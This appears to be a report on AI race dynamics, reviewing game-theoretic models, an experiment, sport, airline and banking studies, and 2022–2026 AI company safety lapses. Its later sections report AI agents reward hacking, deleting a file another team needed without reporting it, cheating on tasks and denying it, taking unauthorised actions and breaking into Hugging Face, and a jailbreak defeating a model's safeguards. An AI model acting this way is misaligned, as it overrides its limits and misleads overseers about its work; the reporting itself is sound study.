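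Firms might even move too slowly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) argue in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. The chance to learn from rivals gives a trailing firm a reason to be patient.

### Two firms that could slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two firms that care only about profit could slow down without government involvement. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge, which neither firm controls, advances at a steady speed g that is slower than full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits,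 and the risk rises or stays the same as capability gets further ahead of safety. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's improves.

Because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm, a trailing firm can race to catch up without adding to it. In the cooperative equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the trailing firm races at full speed while the leader decides whether to wait. If the leader waits long enough, the trailing firm catches up, and the two then advance together at the rate safety knowledge grows. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while its existing models remained dangerous.

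Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous racing is compared with what a firm gives up by slowing down. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g) × (a − b), since the rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g) × a. Fudenberg and Koh turn the danger of racing into a single average rate and compare it with these two amounts:

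- If the danger is below (1 − g) × (a − b), racing is an equilibrium and lasting cooperation between level firms is not.
- If it is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g) × a, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In one of their examples, a is 2, b is 1 and g is one half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which is between them. Measured in units of its starting profit, a firm level with its rival gets 0.4 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But a leader that expects its rival to race whatever happens gets 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, and 0.3448 if it races straight away. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep both firms racing.

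When the danger is low, a referee would have to make racing less profitable, for example through penalties. In the middle range, both firms already want to slow down but neither is confident that the other will reciprocate, so the referee would have to provide that assurance.

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that only the leader creates danger. But a trailing company can also create danger by releasing a model with poor safeguards or letting someone steal its weights. The assumption suits the risk of losing control of the world's most capable system, but not the risk that someone uses a second-best model to make a biological weapon.

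### Hidden progress and late news

So far each firm has seen the other's progress as it happened, but real AI companies use models internally before outsiders learn about them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can break an agreement without its rival noticing. If the lag lasts L, the firm can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races at full speed. When danger is in the middle range and has an upper limit, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

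Fudenberg and Koh, like Amodei, suggest evaluators who work inside the companies. Armstrong and colleagues find that more information is dangerous, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can mainly use information to adjust their safety to how far ahead or behind they are. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other over time, and knowing that cheating will soon come to light keeps them honest. A referee could perhaps discourage some cheating and avoid some of the danger by telling rivals whether each firm is keeping to the agreed pace but not how far apart they are, though neither model tests this.

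In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing can never start again, and its rival finds out only after a delay. Each firm would stop if the other did, but each wants to stop second. If the delay is too long, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Shortening the delay a little may not be enough to rule out these equilibria.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because a firm then loses little by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Much faster detection restores that equilibrium. Anyone planning a coordinated pause should therefore aim to confirm compliance almost immediately.

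### Three identical labs and the price of a month

Gan models the race numerically, following three identical labs from the point at which AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and each month of head start improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

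If each lab puts half its computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

An extra month gives safety research time to catch up. Gan's central question is how much danger the month must remove before a lab accepts the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period. If one rule set the same pace for all the labs, they would accept a month that removed 0.25% of hazard, just enough to make up for getting their money later. A lab that is racing demands

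N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the prize's share of the industry's value (which Gan sets at one half), and κ (7.5%) measures how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds. With three labs the total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the discount rate. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from the delay in receiving money, 0.50 from the lab ignoring the two thirds of the danger that falls on its rivals, and 7.5 from competition for the prize.

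This produces very different races:

| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, or 91% of the gap. If each lab has to count all the danger its own research adds before the contest is removed, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the race begins with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

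Gan fitted the strength of the contest to make his labs race at this speed, so these percentages show only what would have to be true for labs to race this hard. They are weak evidence that the prize is what drives real companies.

Gan's comparison of unilateral and common restraint is more useful to a referee. If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is only 27% of what the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan's result suggests that this effect, though real, may be too small to rely on.

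Gan then applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which companies promised safety audits but no limit on speed. The Accord leaves the 8.3% unchanged, so the labs still race. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs in the model would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If they also followed a common speed limit, it would be 4%. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

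Because his labs are identical, his results do not show whether a leader or a trailing lab takes more risk, but his formula for the prize offers a clue. When all three labs are level, arriving a month sooner raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5%, before counting the extra danger. If one lab is a year ahead of the other two, the figure is 2.1% for the leader and 2.3% for each trailing lab. These figures are close because a losing lab keeps a business worth a third of the prize. If losers got nothing, the figures would be 3.4% for the leader and 5.8% for each trailing lab. A trailing lab therefore has a much stronger reason to hurry than the leader only if losing labs get almost nothing.

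### Which assumptions decide who takes more risk

The models' predictions differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what a loser keeps, where the danger comes from and how much a small lead is worth. A designer can use the table to check which assumptions fit a particular race.

| Result | Assumptions that lead to it | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The trailing firm takes more risk | Losing is almost as bad as a disaster, and the trailing side's inferior technology has a fair chance of winning | Stafford and colleagues |
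| | Each team knows only its own capability, so weak teams know they have little to lose | Armstrong and colleagues |
| | Losers get almost nothing | Gan, with a one-year gap added |
| The leader takes more risk | Losing is bearable or inferior technology rarely wins, and the leader has a safer version to use | Stafford and colleagues |
| | All the danger comes from the most advanced model | Fudenberg and Koh |
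| | Capabilities are public and the smallest lead wins, so the trailing team cuts more but only the leader's safety counts | Armstrong and colleagues |
| Closeness matters most | Capabilities are public, and the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows | Armstrong and colleagues |
| | A small lead greatly improves the chance of winning | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| | Losers keep a substantial business, so the pull of the prize is strongest when labs are level | Gan, with a one-year gap added |

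## What experiments and other industries show about falling behind

The formal models differ on who takes more risk, so this section looks at what people and companies have done when they fell behind. In one experiment, people competed in a simplified AI race. The rest of the evidence comes from sport, aviation and banking, where researchers can study thousands of real decisions, though none of them concern AI.

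### An AI race with a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each player played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Players could see each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

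Whoever had taken more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units (about 3p) more than Safe in every round, whatever the other player did.

Choosing Unsafe carried a private risk that the winner would suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers could not suffer a setback, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

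The main analysis covers the 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two sets of predictions before collecting data, and neither was correct. The first was that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The second was that people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe.

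Players in the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant.

The maximum risk may have mattered so little partly because a single shortcut raised the chance of a setback only slightly. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe eight times wins by half a step. Even with a 90% maximum, the chance of a setback is only 10%, and the player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize. But the opponent can respond with a shortcut too.

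### How far the experiment supports its title

After the preregistered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The claim in their paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, comes from this exploratory work. Patterns that researchers find by searching are more likely to be flukes than ones they predicted.

Their results are coefficients from a logistic regression, which are easier to read as changes in the odds. The odds of Unsafe are the chance that a player chooses Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a factor's coefficient gives the number by which that factor multiplies the odds.

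The clearest result is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among players who had just played Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.84 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

Each step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Equivalently, each step behind raised the odds by 34%, enough to move a 50% chance to 57%. But this result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05), and it depends on including each player's first-round choice in the calculation. Without that, the coefficient is −0.238 and p is 0.113.

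It also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. A second coefficient of 0.466 (p = 0.011) adjusts the effect of position for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Adding it to −0.296 gives 0.170, so for these players being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The full set of coefficients gives four cases:

| Choices in the previous round | Each step ahead multiplies the odds of Unsafe by |
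|---|---|
| Both players Safe | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 1.19 |
| Both players Unsafe | 1.23 |

Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so both players can have chosen Safe in only a minority of rounds. In a simpler version of the analysis, which gives position a single effect across all four cases, each step a player was ahead raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 11%, though this result was not quite significant.

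Falling behind may still have an effect, but the rules of the game make it hard to isolate. Everyone moves at least one step per round, and only players who choose Unsafe move faster. The player who is ahead has therefore always chosen Unsafe more often, and a one-step lead means exactly two more Unsafe choices. Risk-takers will tend to be ahead and to keep taking risks, which could hide a real tendency for players to gamble when they are behind. Including the first-round choice roughly accounts for this.

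Winners played Unsafe more often than losers because nobody could win outright any other way, so the difference means little. A player in this game could fall behind only by being more careful than the opponent, whereas an AI company can also fall behind through bad luck, lack of money or weaker engineers.

A separate model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gives a similar effect of position (−0.286, p = 0.064). It finds a weaker response to an opponent's Unsafe move, which multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by only 1.33 (p = 0.057). So some of what looks like imitation may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

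In the experiment, after a round in which both players were careful, the one who was behind was probably somewhat more likely to take the next shortcut. The word "drives" in the paper's title is too strong for this result, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as cause and effect. Their evidence that shortcuts spread from one player to the other is better, though it is also exploratory.

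The game is also a poor guide to some parts of a real race because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on strangers. The experiment cannot show whether people would take more care because their choices endangered others, or less because others bore most of the loss.

Because losers faced no risk, a player who expected to lose could also safely earn an extra 3p a round by choosing Unsafe. That gave trailing players a reason to choose it even if they had no hope of catching up. Real trailing companies are not protected from risk in this way. Finally, every pair raced under the same competitive rules. Without a comparison group that developed technology alone, the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to racing.

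### Weightlifters who are just behind

Weightlifting offers a cleaner test of how position affects risk-taking, because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt and often lose their place if they fail the lift. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, followed 3,763 athletes through Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete gets six attempts, and only successful lifts count towards the score. Each extra kilogram raises the possible score but lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so announcing a heavier weight means taking more risk.

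An athlete's rank typically changed by about six places during a competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same person at different ranks on the same day. This removes most of the effect of differences in strength and boldness between athletes.

Athletes announced heavier weights as they dropped from first place to sixth. In sixth place they attempted at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler methods give a difference of less than 1 kg, with the same pattern. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and from about 17th place down athletes took no more risk than the leader. Genakos and Pagliero explain that catching the leaders becomes less likely further down the ranking. This matches the runners in Stafford and colleagues' comparison who give up when they are too far behind.

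The details are also consistent with athletes weighing what they could gain. From one rank to the next, risk-taking rose most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals. Compared with athletes who had rivals close on both sides, those with a rival close only ahead announced about 1.2 kg more, and those with a rival close only behind announced 1.2 kg less. Athletes also took more risk when many competitors had similar scores.

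An athlete attempting the same weight was at least 10% more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first, probably because of the pressure of leading. A leader can therefore make more mistakes without choosing to take more risk, and a referee who watches only for deliberate shortcuts would miss those mistakes.

Not every study finds that trailing competitors take more risks. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* tested for this among professional teams that were behind going into the final stage and could not confirm it.

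A bigger difficulty is that a weightlifter's gamble differs from a safety shortcut, because a failed lift loses the athlete an attempt but harms no bystander. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2017), Genakos compares athletes to a pharmaceutical firm that falls behind in a patent race and starts exploring riskier projects. An AI company could likewise bet on an unusual research idea while keeping every safety test, which might waste its money without endangering anyone. The weightlifting study is good evidence that competitors within reach of a prize accept more uncertainty, but it doesn't show that they would accept more danger to other people.

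### Airlines short of profit

Airlines make choices that affect other people's safety, such as how often to service aircraft and how thoroughly to train crews. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (roughly the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year. Rose adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and changes over time.

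Airlines with higher profits had fewer accidents. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, went with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate alone is just short of statistical significance, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. It is therefore unlikely that the whole pattern arises because some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety.

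The effect seems to come mostly from the smaller airlines. For them, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15–20% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish this difference firmly. The difference is much sharper in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reports at small airlines but more at large ones. Incident reports are less reliable, however, because a careful airline may report more of its problems.

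Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates safety, gives them less freedom to cut back on it. Either would weaken the effect of a bad financial year on their safety spending.

A later study by Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University (BYU), found a different pattern in data on 133 US airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. BYU reports that accident risk was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target, which Madsen estimated from the airline's recent performance. For every 10% that profits differed from the target in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. Madsen doubts that managers decide to sacrifice safety to reach a target, but thinks people take risks to achieve goals without realising it.

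If an airline is already below its target and its profits fall further, Rose's results imply more accidents and Madsen's imply fewer. The studies cover different periods and measure performance differently, so neither refutes the other. Madsen's results are closer to the weightlifters' pattern, in which risk is highest just short of a goal and lower further away.

Both studies provide evidence about financial pressure, but neither measures an airline's position against its rivals. Financial pressure may or may not go with being behind in a race, since the largest airline in a country can lose money while the tenth largest does well.

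### Weak banks

The idea that firms gamble when they have little to lose is best known from banking. If a nearly insolvent bank makes a risky loan that pays off, its owners are saved. If the loan fails, most of the loss falls on depositors or the public insurance fund that protects them. Economists call taking such risks "gambling for resurrection." *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) describes the view that distressed banks do this as prevalent in banking research.

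Spanish loan records support part of this. *Hazardous Times for Monetary Policy* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2014) examined companies' loan applications from 2002 to 2008, focusing on banks with little capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. It compared how different banks treated the same company in the same month, so differences between borrowers could not explain the results.

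When the central bank's short-term interest rate fell by one percentage point, a bank with one standard deviation less capital than another became 8% more likely to lend to a company with a record of bad loans. It also lent 18% more and asked for less collateral, and its loans were 5% more likely to default. Almost all banks lent more to risky companies when rates fell, so having little capital strengthened a temptation that banks with more capital also faced.

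Banks close to failure appear to behave differently. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) examined US banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, each of which included a banking crisis. It classed a bank as distressed if it was in the worst tenth on both its capital and a standard measure of its distance from default.

Over the following year, the average distressed bank became safer. It raised its ratio of capital to assets by about 0.8 percentage points outside a crisis and by less during one. Distressed banks closed branches, cut staff, reduced dividends and raised new capital. Their share of bad loans fell and their earnings became steadier. The banks that later failed also shrank and cut staff beforehand, but heavy losses still depleted their capital.

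Ben-David and colleagues point out that this is an average, so some banks may have gambled. Others might have cut their risks further if they'd had more of their own money at stake. Banks could also have taken risks that the data don't capture, although Ben-David and colleagues think it unlikely that the average bank did.

A possible example comes from 2022, when US interest rates rose quickly and the value of banks' long-term assets fell. A bank can protect itself with a hedge, a contract that pays out if rates rise. The Hoover Institution describes research that found the banks with the most fragile funding sold or reduced their hedges. This let them report profits at once but left them exposed if rates kept rising. But few banks had much protection to give up. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that banks had hedged only 6% of their assets.

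Weak banks may take extra risks while they still have room to, and retreat once failure is close. The Spanish and American studies use different measures in different countries, so this is only a guess. Fear of losing a valuable business could explain the retreat. In a model by Varraso (2025), banks with little capital take less interest-rate risk because failure would cost them their future profits, even though deposit insurance gives them an incentive to take more.

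Supervision is another possible reason. A US law of 1991 required regulators to step in early when a bank's capital fell too low, and distressed banks reduced their debts more after it passed. Ben-David and colleagues warn that the law was a response to a crisis, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes at the time.

### What carries over to companies with boards and investors

Players in the experiments were anonymous and played for a £2 prize, whereas a company has its future at stake, a board to answer to and a reputation to protect. The airline and bank studies are more useful because they cover real companies with owners, managers and customers. In those studies, companies with weak finances sometimes took more risk with other people's safety or money, but many didn't, and the differences were moderate. The studies don't suggest that trailing firms are generally reckless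 and leaders generally careful.

Boards and investors can push a company toward risk or away from it. They have a business to protect, which may be why distressed banks retreated from risk. They also set the targets that Madsen found dangerous when a company is just about to reach them. Some researchers expect publicly traded banks to gamble more, since their investors spread their money over many companies and can bear the loss of one. But Ben-David and colleagues found little difference between public and private banks in distress.

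Reputation restrains companies most when outsiders can see their failures. Rose notes that airlines can hardly conceal an accident, and federal investigators keep careful records of each one. Skipped safety work at an AI company is much harder to see, so reputation will restrain AI companies less than it restrains airlines.

The field studies also come from industries that already have a referee. Airlines operate under the FAA's rules, and bank supervisors can close a bank. Madsen calls aviation a conservative test for this reason and thinks the pattern might be stronger in less regulated industries. The fact that distressed banks pulled back from risk is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would do so without a referee. The strength of supervision may matter too. Chicago Booth's *US Banks’ Big Interest Rate Gamble* reports that in 2022, banks under federal regulators were less likely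 than those under state regulators to relabel assets in a way that kept losses out of their accounts.

These studies are a reason for a referee to watch an AI company's finances as well as its place in the race. A leader that must soon raise money to keep operating may resemble a struggling small airline more closely than a trailing firm with a rich parent does. The referee should also look for points where the rewards jump, such as a funding round or a major contract that depends on matching a rival's model. If companies behave like weightlifters, the one just short of such a jump will be the most tempted to cut corners on safety, whatever its overall rank.

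Publishing a ranking of companies' AI capabilities could increase the temptation to cut safety corners. Genakos and Pagliero conclude that telling athletes their rank leads those just behind the leaders to take more risk. Their athletes always knew the rankings, though, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without them. A referee could avoid adding to the pressure by publishing how well each company meets safety requirements without ranking their models' capabilities.

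## How AI companies behave without a referee

AI companies have a short track record, but some have moved from the back of the field to the front since 2022, and journalists have reported what happened to their safety work as they did. If falling behind is the main reason companies cut corners, most of the lapses should come from firms that were behind.

### Eight cases from 2022 to 2026

The present race took off when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalls that just before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to set off a race. The delay didn't prevent one, and Amodei thinks it had real commercial consequences. A company's story about its own restraint deserves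 some suspicion, but ChatGPT's success makes those consequences believable.

Google had strong language models in 2022 but no public chatbot, so it fell behind when ChatGPT came out. The New York Times reported that managers declared a "code red" that December. In January 2023, the paper reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release and speed up its ethics reviews. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. According to Bloomberg, the head of the review team had overruled her staff, who thought Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. She replied that a group of senior managers had made the decision and approved only a limited, experimental launch.

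The Chinese company DeepSeek was also catching up when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Researchers at Cisco used a technique for getting past safeguards to test R1 with 50 harmful requests, and it blocked none. But OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to block them 86% of the time in the same comparison, so weak safeguards were not limited to the trailing company.

Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. TechCrunch quoted safety researchers at two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, who called this irresponsible and reckless. An adviser to xAI answered that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a report the following month.

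Leading companies have taken shortcuts too. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024 to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to check OpenAI's newest models, while one person who tested GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. That may be true, and a shorter test isn't always worse.

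Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro topped a popular public ranking in March 2025, but Google did not publish the model's safety report until about three weeks after the release. The company called the release experimental and said it had tested the model.

OpenAI's supervision also lapsed in the July 2026 accident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the break-in.

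| Date | Company | Position at the time | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic | Near the front, no public product | Held back its first Claude for about six months | CFR |
| Early 2023 | Google | Behind in chatbots | Sped up reviews and released Bard over staff objections | New York Times, Bloomberg |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | At the front | Fitted GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week | Washington Post |
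| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Behind but catching up | Released R1 with very weak safeguards | Cisco |
| March 2025 | Google | At the front | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report | Company's publication dates |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | In a close contest for first | Gave some testers days instead of months | Financial Times |
| July 2025 | xAI | A late starter with top scores on some tests | Released Grok 4 without a safety report | TechCrunch |
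| July 2026 | OpenAI | In a close contest for first | Failed to notice what its own agents were doing | Nolan, thezvi |

Seven of the eight cases are lapses or alleged lapses, and only two of those seven came from a company that was clearly behind. This counts somewhat against a simple version of the argument that trailing firms are the ones tempted to cut safety corners. It fits the models in which a close race tempts every firm.

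The sample is far too small and lopsided to settle the matter, though. Reporters write more about OpenAI than about a struggling start-up, and former OpenAI employees talk to the press. Nobody has counted the releases that went well. A shortcut that caused no harm and was never leaked by an employee would not appear in the table.

"Ahead" is also hard to define, because companies can rank differently on benchmark scores, revenue and unreleased models. A February 2026 Reuters headline, listed in a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026), described Google as going from laggard to leader. By September, Karpf thought Anthropic was winning.

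Google provides the best single comparison because it has been both behind and in front. In 2023, when it was behind, it deliberately accepted more risk and overrode its own reviewers. After it had moved to the front, its lapse was publishing a document late. The 2023 lapse looks worse, which gives some support to the argument that trailing firms are tempted to cut safety corners, but Google had also changed its leadership structure and products in between.

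In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, New York legislator Alex Bores describes how such lapses could spread. One company tests for six months and loses customers to a rival that tests for three. It then cuts its own testing to three months, and both go on to two months and then one. Bores, who was defending his own bill, says this is already happening but names no company. OpenAI's shrinking test times resemble this pattern, but none of the reports shows that OpenAI was copying a rival's shorter tests. A launch date could have had the same effect.

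### How the companies rate on safety

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta came fourth. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral.

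The three best grades went to companies at the front of the race, which is consistent with the argument. But the reviewers relied largely on public documents, plus a survey that four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy, or a small staff with no time for questionnaires, as well as poor safety work. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

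The same reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. This doesn't prove that leaders are less trustworthy, since a firm that never made such a promise can't break it, but it does expose a weakness in voluntary pledges. A company gives up nothing by promising to stop at a level of danger that is still years away. The leader reaches that level before its rivals, so it is the first to learn what it would lose by keeping the promise.

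### Why a model that cheats does not prove its maker careless

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the way its work is scored instead of doing the job properly. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

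The table combines results from Gray Swan's own page with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Maker | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
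| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates. But one Google model cheated nearly eight times as often as another from the same year. Google's culture and its place in the race can't have changed that much between the two, so something about the models themselves must explain most of the difference. The low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore don't show that the leaders are careful and the others are not.

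Models usually learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for getting results, because cheating can get results too. A company may have run every test on the list, found the cheating and not known how to fix it. Another might train its model not to cheat but still guard the weights badly. Cheating is a flaw in the product, so a referee can't use it alone to judge whether people at the company cut corners.

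The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Stricter instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them. A company's models could therefore appear to cheat about a quarter as often just because a tester worded the instructions differently.

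The companies that do best in Gray Swan's tests have done worse in others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five frontier models, all five cheated and most would not admit it. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reports that agents running on those two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online. The break-in at Hugging Face was an attempt to cheat on a test. OpenAI may have learned from it and fixed the problem by November, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not bring out that kind of behaviour.

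Gray Swan's tests of safeguards are somewhat better evidence of a developer's effort, because developers build safeguards deliberately. An attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon, a much smaller gap than the one for cheating. A good result could still come about either because the developer worked hard or because the model was easier to protect. The reports about Bard and GPT-4o are more direct evidence, since they describe how long the tests took and who overruled whom. A referee looking for shortcuts needs internal records like these as well as access to the finished model.

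### Position or culture

A company's safety grade may reflect both its usual level of care and the effect of its place in the race, and one grade per company isn't enough to separate the two. For example, xAI may have failed the index because it was behind, or because its managers would have cared little about safety reports in any position.

Being careful could also help a company become the leader, since customers may prefer a careful company. A leader also has more money to spend on safety staff. Besides trailing the American leaders, DeepSeek and Mistral differ from them in country, size and their policy of releasing model weights.

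A fair test would follow the same companies as they move up and down, as the weightlifting study followed athletes. But the index covers only nine companies, compared with 3,763 athletes in that study. In the index's latest edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These are ranks, so a company can fall just because others improved, and the grades come with no matching record of each firm's capabilities. A referee that recorded both grades and capabilities for several years could test the argument properly.

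A referee should therefore not infer a firm's conduct from its position in the race. Inspecting only the trailing firms would have missed most of the lapses in the table of cases.

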